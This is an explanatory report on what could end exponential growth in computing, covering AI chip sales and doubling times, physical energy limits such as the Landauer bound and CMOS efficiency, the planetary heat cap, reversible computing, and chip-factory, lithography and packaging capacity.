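# What will end exponential growth in computing: government intervention and physical and economic limits

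## What is growing exponentially in computing, and how fast?

Exponential growth in computing means that computing power tends to multiply by a similar factor each year. Engineers first described it in the 1960s, when they counted the transistors on a chip. Since 2022 the fastest growth has been in chips built for artificial intelligence, whose combined capacity has more than doubled every year. This growth can't continue forever in a finite world, and the things that could stop it include the physics of the transistor, the output of chip factories, supplies of materials and electricity, investors' money and government decisions. Judging which of these will stop it requires knowing which quantity is growing, because people use "computing power" to mean several quantities that grow at very different rates.

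### Doubling times and units

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor, g, every year. After t years, an initial amount N becomes N × gᵗ. The doubling time T satisfies gᵀ = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln g. If g is 2.5, T is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Modest differences in g compound into large ones. Over five years, a quantity multiplies by about 98 if g is 2.5 and by about 391 if g is 3.3.

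Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Chips often multiply and add in one go, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts that as two FLOP, as is usual. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a machine's speed. "AI compute" can mean either the operations a task uses or the capacity of the chips. The tasks are mainly training, which builds an AI model, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users.

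AI chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count of them is of little use. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on the AI industry, converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion compares each chip's theoretical top speed at 8-bit precision, which is low but good enough for much AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 quadrillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's later GB200 counts as 2.53.

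Chips rarely sustain their peak speed, and the fraction they reach depends on the task and on how quickly memory can supply data. Measured growth therefore depends on the unit used. In November 2026, Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a fair measure of how much hardware exists but a poorer measure of the useful work it does.

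### Four quantities under one name

Moore's law describes the growth in the number of transistors, or microscopic switches, on a chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, or growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Moore's law is an observation about an industry and its investments, not a law of nature. Nvidia's flagship AI chips have kept to this pace if the two joined pieces of silicon in the B200 are counted as one chip. The A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and the B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, nearly four times as many in just under four years. Each piece of silicon in the B200 has 104 billion transistors, so the number per piece took about four years to double.

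Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which means a doubling every 2.6 years. In Epoch AI's table of chip sales, the estimated price is about $12,000 for an A100 and $25,000 for its successor, the H100. An A100 has 0.32 of an H100's speed, so matching one H100 took roughly $38,000 of A100s. A dollar therefore bought about 50% more speed when spent on H100s. These prices include the chip designer's profit, so price-performance can rise or fall with profit margins even when the technology doesn't change.

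The world's stock of AI chips grows much faster, because buyers spend more each year and get more computing power for each dollar. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Not all of these were running. Working capacity was equivalent to about 16 million H100s if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

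The number of operations used to train leading models has grown fastest of all. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 analysis of more than 500 AI supercomputers, reports that for the most notable models it has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database in December 2026, puts the factor at 4.3. For the largest language models alone, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 5. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. One H100 at peak speed would take 15,000 years to do that many operations, and 100,000 of them would take 55 days. The recent part of this trend is the least certain, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are the newest and most capable.

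| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 1.4× | 2 years |
| Computing speed per dollar | about 1.3× | 2.6 years |
| AI compute sold per quarter | about 2.5× (since 2024) | 9 months |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3× (in 2025) | 7–8 months |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4–5× | 5–6 months |

Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have been taking a larger share of that stock. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI extends these rates in an example where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about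 80% within five. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, this kind of growth must end regardless of physical limits or policy. After that, developers can enlarge their training runs faster than the world stock grows only by running them for longer or by diverting chips from other work, and both of these options are limited too.

### What the chip sales show

The most recent measurement of the total is by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026). They found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

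Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so figures like these have to be estimated from other data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a dataset that covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides quarterly revenue among chip types, partly using what executives tell investors, and then uses estimated prices to calculate how many chips were sold. It converts these counts to H100-equivalents using each chip's 8-bit speed. The margins of error are wide. For H100s and closely related chips sold in the last quarter of 2023, the central estimate is 422,000, with a range of 356,000 to 501,000. Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei literally because it has no revenue model for that company.

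Nvidia's sales were almost flat through most of 2022, then surged in 2023. It sold an estimated 71,000, 74,000 and 77,000 H100-equivalents in the second, third and fourth quarters of 2022. In the fourth quarter of 2023 it sold about 450,000, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia was raising production of the H100 just as the orders arrived.

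That surge also explains most of the difference between 2.5 and the 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months, that Epoch AI published in January 2026 and that is still widely quoted. Both estimates come from quarterly sales, but the earlier one fitted a single trend to all the quarters since 2022, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Including the sixfold jump made that trend steeper. *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the earlier estimate, so 2.5 lies just below it. The 2.5 figure is the better guide to the present pace, because the jump at the start of the boom was a one-time event. It is also close to an older trend in Epoch AI's *nvidia chip production* data, which show the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips growing about 2.3 times a year from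 2019.

It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between products. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

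The 2.5-fold annual growth is in additions, and the total stock grows at a slightly different rate. If the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were three times the figure of a year before, buyers added about 13 million during 2025. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, or 2.7 times its size at the end of 2025. Each further year at that pace would bring the stock's annual growth factor closer to 2.5. If additions instead stay at 33 million a year after 2026, the stock will still grow by about 60% in 2027 and 40% in 2028, ignoring retired chips. An end to exponential growth would therefore show up first in quarterly sales, while the stock would keep rising for years.

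### Spending times price-performance

The compute that buyers acquire in a year equals the money they spend on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. If C is new compute, S spending and P price-performance, then C = S × P, and the same relation holds for growth from one year to the next:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

The largest buyers of compute are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, has been growing by about 70% a year. With price-performance rising by 30% a year, they add 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much new compute each year as the year before, a doubling time of ten and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, spending accounts for two thirds of that growth and price-performance for one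 third.

The measured figure of 2.5 is somewhat higher. The identity is exact only when S covers the same chips as C, and hyperscalers' capital expenditure only approximates spending on those chips, because it includes buildings and power equipment and leaves out every other buyer. The 30% is also a historical average, and the mix of chips has been changing. Epoch AI's sales table values Google's TPU v6e at about $4,100 for 0.93 of an H100's speed, against $25,000 for the H100. When more of the money goes to chips like the TPU v6e, the average dollar buys more compute even if no single product gets cheaper. Epoch AI treats the calculation as rough and expects "something like 2-3×" from 70% growth in spending.

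The identity is rough, but it makes it possible to compare limits that otherwise have little in common. If spending levelled off while chips kept improving at 30% a year, new compute would take 2.6 years to double, and if chips stopped improving while spending kept growing at its current rate, it would take 16 months. The minimum energy that physics requires for each operation limits price-performance, as does the rising cost of chip factories. Spending, which for AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, depends on how long investors are willing to fund it. A shortage of electricity or permits would also limit spending, after some delay, because few companies keep buying chips they cannot plug in.

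### When one exponential ended

One of computing's exponential trends has already ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Shrinking divides C by k and V² by k², and lets the transistor switch k times as fast, so power per transistor falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k at about 1.4, a typical step between generations, a chip of unchanged size got twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, on the same power.

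Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers reduce the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Supply voltages therefore stayed near one volt. If a transistor shrinks by a factor of k in each dimension and runs k times as fast at the same voltage, it uses as much power as before. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so that area gives off k² times the heat. Designers had to stop raising clock speeds. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004, and Intel cancelled the version meant to reach 4 billion.

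Transistors kept shrinking, though, and designers used the extra ones to do many calculations at once, so total computing speed kept rising after clock speeds stopped growing. Intel and AMD put two processors on one chip in 2005. Graphics processors, which already used many small arithmetic units side by side to draw images, suited the large matrix multiplications of AI. An H100 runs at less than 2 billion cycles per second, about half the clock speed of that Pentium 4, but it has nearly 17,000 ordinary arithmetic units, plus special circuits for matrices.

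The replacement for Dennard scaling has been more expensive for the user. Under Dennard scaling, a new chip was faster on the same power. Since then, the power per chip has risen, from 400 watts for an A100 to 700 for an H100. Energy efficiency, the number of operations performed per joule of electricity, is still improving. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 with its share of the server draws about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast, which is about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. But efficiency has improved less than speed, so each new chip needs more electricity than the one it replaces. Growth in total computing now depends heavily on buying and powering more chips, which is why spending matters so much in the identity. Computing kept growing after clock speeds stalled around 2004 because engineers already had an alternative, but there is no guarantee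 that they will have one at the next limit.

### From design to electricity

Making and running an AI chip involves several industries. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design chips, and most of them leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that TSMC now earns about a third of its revenue from AI chips. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. Server makers build these units into racks for data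 centres, many of which belong to the hyperscalers. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All this compute needs electricity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts its worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state. These stages expand at different speeds: a packaging line takes perhaps a year or two to add, and a new chip factory or power station takes several. The stage that holds the others back at a given time is the binding constraint, and extra capacity elsewhere adds no computing power until that stage expands.

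## How much computing does physics allow?

Heat would limit computing even if every stage of chip production could expand indefinitely. A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. The most computing people can do in a year is the energy they can use for it multiplied by the number of operations per joule. Physics limits both numbers, so it limits the world's total computing, regardless of who owns the chips.

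### The least heat per bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0 leaves one possible state where there were two, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joule per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, the heat E released for each erased bit therefore satisfies

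E ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary logic constantly erases bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) measures the loss as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. An AND gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it loses one bit.

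Real gates release far more heat than this minimum. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joule, some 3,500 times the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for energy-saving circuits, puts the gap at about a million times. Estimates vary because the energy depends on the voltage, the size of the gate and the wiring it drives. CMOS, the technology used in nearly all present chips, stores a bit as electric charge and changes it by draining the charge to ground, which wastes all the stored energy, however small the Landauer limit is.

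A charge that holds only kT ln 2 of energy is too small to store a bit reliably. Thermal motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt, which is one half when E = kT ln 2. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would allow about 600 errors a second. A barrier of 60 kT, which is 87 times the Landauer limit, would allow about one error every nine days.

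### The limit for CMOS

Chips use most of their energy to move data rather than to do arithmetic. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a 16-bit operation typically takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from memory outside the chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation itself. Chips stay efficient only by using each number they fetch many times.

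The energy used by wires is hard to reduce. As with a transistor, it depends on capacitance and voltage, and the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, even as transistors shrank. Lowering the voltage would save energy in both wires and transistors, but leakage, which ended Dennard scaling, prevents designers from lowering it very far. Present chips use about 0.7 volts. A transistor can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but in the circuits that Ho and colleagues cite, total energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts, because below that the extra leakage outweighs the savings.

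Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient CMOS could become by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

They assume one wire per switch and choose a range for each quantity:

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joule | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
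| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch; control circuits add more |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing between transistors |
| Capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 picofarads | at best ten times lower than today |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | theory at the low end, industry forecasts at the high end |

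They leave leakage out of the sum. They calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, while the same number of modern ones, with gates that wrap around a raised fin of silicon, would leak about 0.01 watt.

At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joule per operation, which gives 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and found a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because in most draws either the transistor energy or the wire energy is far above its midpoint and makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the likely range is about 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶. This estimate may be optimistic because the model includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy used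 to move data to and from memory.

### When chips would reach it

The limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule is for 4-bit numbers, while the usual efficiency figure for an H100, 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, is for 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n² small multiplications, so a 16-bit operation needs roughly 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. Ho and colleagues therefore put the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of an H100. Without this conversion, the limit would appear to be 3,400 times the efficiency of an H100, and the forecast date would be eight years later.

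Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) also measures efficiency for 16-bit numbers. At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes ln 207 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in 2038.

Extrapolating from newer chips gives a somewhat later date. Nvidia specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips, which at peak perform 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, counting power for the whole site. An H100 performs about 7 × 10¹¹, counting its share of the server's power, so 16-bit efficiency has risen roughly 2.3-fold in four years, or 23% a year. For 8-bit operations, the gain is fivefold, or 50% a year, because Nvidia has devoted more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from doing simpler operations.

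Rubin is between 170 and 340 times less efficient than the CMOS limit, depending on the format. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit between 2041 and 2043. A fivefold error in the limit would shift that date by about five years either way. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that the efficiency of machine-learning processors doubled only every three years. At that pace, chips would not reach the limit until about 2050.

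Progress would probably slow well before then, since the easiest savings come first. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, the growth rate of computing power per dollar falls in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling. If energy efficiency followed the same rule, starting at Rubin's level and initially growing 40% a year, it would still be about one-seventh of the limit after 15 years.

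### How much heat the Earth can take

*GATE* also sets a cap on the world's total computing. It multiplies an efficiency of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, taken from Ho and colleagues, by 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth in a year. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year, so the cap is about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year.

The 1% cap is a judgement about how much heating people would accept. The cap is 1.7 million gigawatts, nearly 90 times humanity's current energy use. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Spread over the Earth's surface, the cap comes to 3.4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Computing at the cap would change the climate considerably if the energy came from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels.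 Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. But at 20% efficiency they would have to cover roughly a third of the world's land.

The present stock of chips is far below the cap. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, running all year at peak speed, would perform

20 million × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

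The cap is about 160 million times higher. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world would reach it after ln(1.6 × 10⁸) / ln 2.5 = 20.6 years, in about 2046.

Changing most of the assumptions moves this date by only a few years. The cap counts 4-bit operations while H100-equivalents count 8-bit ones, and converting the cap to 8-bit operations brings the date forward by a year and a half. If Ho and colleagues were wrong by a factor of five, the date would move by less than two years. Allowing only a tenth as much heat would bring it forward by two and a half years. The growth rate matters more. The world would take 24 years to reach the cap if computing grew 2.2-fold a year, and 16 years if it grew 3.3-fold.

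Growth would also slow before computing reached the cap. In *GATE*'s formula, a stock of hardware that could perform Q operations a year delivers only Q / (1 + Q/C), where C is the cap. When Q equals C, heat makes half of the hardware's capacity unusable.

Waste heat sets a date by which exponential growth on Earth must end, but growth is unlikely to last that long, and other limits could easily end it a decade sooner. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, power use grows 1.8-fold a year, and by about 2034 AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

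### Lower precision and new devices

Chip designers can raise the cap by using fewer bits per number, but they have little left to gain. By the same square law, a 1-bit operation would take a sixteenth of the energy of a 4-bit one. The same energy would then allow 16 times as many operations, which is only three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, and each operation would do less useful work.

New kinds of device could improve efficiency further. Ho and colleagues exclude several from their estimate, including chips that compute with analogue signals or electron spins, and chips that do arithmetic inside the memory. If such devices still erase bits, Landauer's principle applies to them too. Takahashi estimates that an operation on n-bit numbers loses between n and n log n bits, which is four to eight bits for 4-bit numbers. A device working exactly at the Landauer limit could perform between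 4 × 10¹⁹ and 9 × 10¹⁹ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times the CMOS limit. That would postpone the planetary cap by only about ten years and leave no margin for reliability.

Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The minimum heat per bit is lower at low temperatures, but a refrigerator needs energy to pump that heat out to the warmer surroundings. With an ideal refrigerator, the total is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings, and with a real one it is higher.

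### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for operations that lose no information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how a computer could avoid losing any. It keeps every intermediate value while it calculates, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate values are blank again. It must be possible to work out each gate's inputs from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which don't change. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

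The circuit must also recover its electrical energy instead of draining it to ground. Adiabatic circuits do this by charging and discharging their wires gradually, often with an inductor that stores the recovered energy for the next cycle. Slower charging loses less energy as heat. According to *RENESIS*, halving the energy per operation roughly halves the speed, so the operator needs about twice as many chips for the same output. At present, reversible computing would therefore reduce heat but raise total costs, since Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, against $30,000 for the chip.

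Running calculations backwards also takes extra memory or time. Bennett's original method needs memory in proportion to the length of the calculation. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) explains that a computer can instead save its state only at certain checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. With room for S checkpoints, it can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps without erasing anything. Each additional checkpoint doubles the maximum number of steps but nearly triples the work. With 11 checkpoints, Bennett's version of this scheme takes 59,049 moves to complete 1,024 steps, or about 58 moves per step.

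Thumann and Soloveichik calculate when erasing is the better choice. If erasing a checkpoint takes less energy than one reversible move, the computer should erase every old checkpoint immediately. If a reversible move takes one unit of energy, an erasure takes eight, and memory holds four checkpoints, the best schedule for a long calculation uses nine reversible moves and one erasure in each block of four steps. This schedule uses (9 + 8) / 4 = 4.25 units per step, less than half the 9 units used by erasing every time, but it requires more than twice as many reversible moves.

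How much memory a reversible program needs depends on the task. Demaine and colleagues list a way to search a network that erases nothing and needs at most a constant factor more time and memory than the ordinary method. But for Floyd–Warshall, a standard method of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of V places, the reversible version needs memory in proportion to V³ instead of V². For 1,000 places, that is about 1,000 times as much. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) also points out that if a computer keeps filling blank memory instead of erasing the old, preparing the blank memory still takes energy.

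Engineers have built working reversible circuits, but only small ones. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, and none has scaled up to a commercial product. The paper attributes this to the inductors, which waste too much energy or store too little at the speeds chips need, and proposes superconducting inductors instead. One layer of these could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a reversible version of Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

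The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London start-up Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes its energy-recycling power supply, which sits on the chip. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* reports that Ice River cut power use by around 30%, about as much as AI chips ordinarily improve in a year. Vaire achieved this with simple logic. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* describes shift registers and adders made with a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old. The science site FirstPrinciples mentions theoretical gains of up to 4,000-fold and a plan for a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, but the 30% result is still far from either.

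A more speculative approach would replace the transistor. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes storing ordinary bits in electron spins and rotating the spins to compute. With the energy losses assumed for an existing device, a gate would use about 100 times the Landauer energy at 4 kelvin. Cooling, even with an ideal refrigerator, would raise the total to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule, within the range that Ho and colleagues give for one switch of a future transistor. A CMOS gate needs several transistors, so the spin gate could still use less energy. Loss calculates that better devices could use less than the Landauer energy, but nobody has built a processor this way.

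### Much higher theoretical limits

Some calculations give far higher limits. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He used a theorem of quantum mechanics which states that a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinct states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. He set E to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.

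*GATE*'s cap for the whole Earth is about 6 × 10³⁰ operations a second, so Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be nearly 10²⁰ times as fast as CMOS chips running at that cap. To approach that speed, engineers would have to convert the computer's entire mass into energy and control every particle of the resulting plasma, at hundreds of millions of degrees. Nobody has proposed a way to build such a machine, and chips made of ordinary matter would overheat the Earth long before their speed approached Lloyd's figure.

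## Can chip factories keep up, and at what cost?

Chip factories limit computing much sooner than heat does. By early 2026 the makers of AI chips and their main parts had sold almost everything they could produce that year, and they need one to five years to add capacity. Output can stall for lack of logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), memory, packaging, or the machines that print the circuits.

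### Machines that print circuits

A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and add thin layers of metal or insulator. They repeat this for dozens of layers. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships.

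A chip's finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that emits this light. Mirrors, not lenses, project the light onto the wafer, because glass would absorb it. For coarser layers, fabs use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, usually with a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

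In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 water-immersion machines. It plans to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring EUV capacity to about 110 machines. By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected supply to fall short of demand in both years and wanted to expand by more than 30% in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers have already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

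These figures are yearly deliveries, and the world's stock of machines grows more slowly. ASML sold about 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025, so 65 more raise the stock by just over 20%. Planned deliveries would raise it by about 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028. Fabs can also upgrade machines already in use, so the number of wafers they can print grows somewhat faster than the number of machines. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, but they don't change how many ASML can build.

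### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3- to 5-nanometre processes for the chips of 2025. (These names refer to generations of technology and no longer match the size of any part of a transistor.) Most new AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, use a 3-nanometre process. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity to reach between 140,000 and 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand was about three times capacity. Some customers have reportedly offered double the usual price.

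TSMC can't respond quickly. Wei told investors that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, the industry site SemiWiki reports. He expects TSMC's 2026 investment to contribute little to that year's output and only marginally to 2027's, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production, which is possible because the two processes share 85–90% of their tools.

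On its October 2026 investor call, TSMC said that two new 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan should start production in the first halves of 2027 and 2028, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). This expansion breaks with TSMC's past practice, since it normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. TSMC expects capacity for its newer 2-nanometre process to grow 70% a year through 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028*, 2026), and Wei said in October that it would more than double in 2027. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction. Even so, Wei told investors that the shortfall was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

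AI companies can still get more wafers by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment. AI's share is growing fastest at 3 nanometres, where SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by IFP, expects AI to take about 60% of TSMC's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, at the expense of customers such as Apple and Qualcomm.

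Displacing other buyers can sustain fast growth for only a few years:

growth in AI compute = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in compute per wafer

Suppose the supply of advanced wafers grows 25% a year, about as fast as the stock of EUV machines, and each wafer yields 30% more computing speed every year. For new AI compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, AI's share of those wafers must then rise 2.5 / (1.25 × 1.3) = 1.54-fold a year. Starting from 12% in 2025, the share would reach 100% in about 2030. After that, new AI compute could grow only 1.6-fold a year. If compute per wafer grew 50% a year instead, the share would reach 100% in about 2032. Either date would really be somewhat earlier, since data centres also need ordinary processors and network chips from the same fabs.

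### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

AI designers have no such reserve in packaging. Most leading AI chips use a TSMC method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them much more densely than an ordinary circuit board could. CoWoS was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

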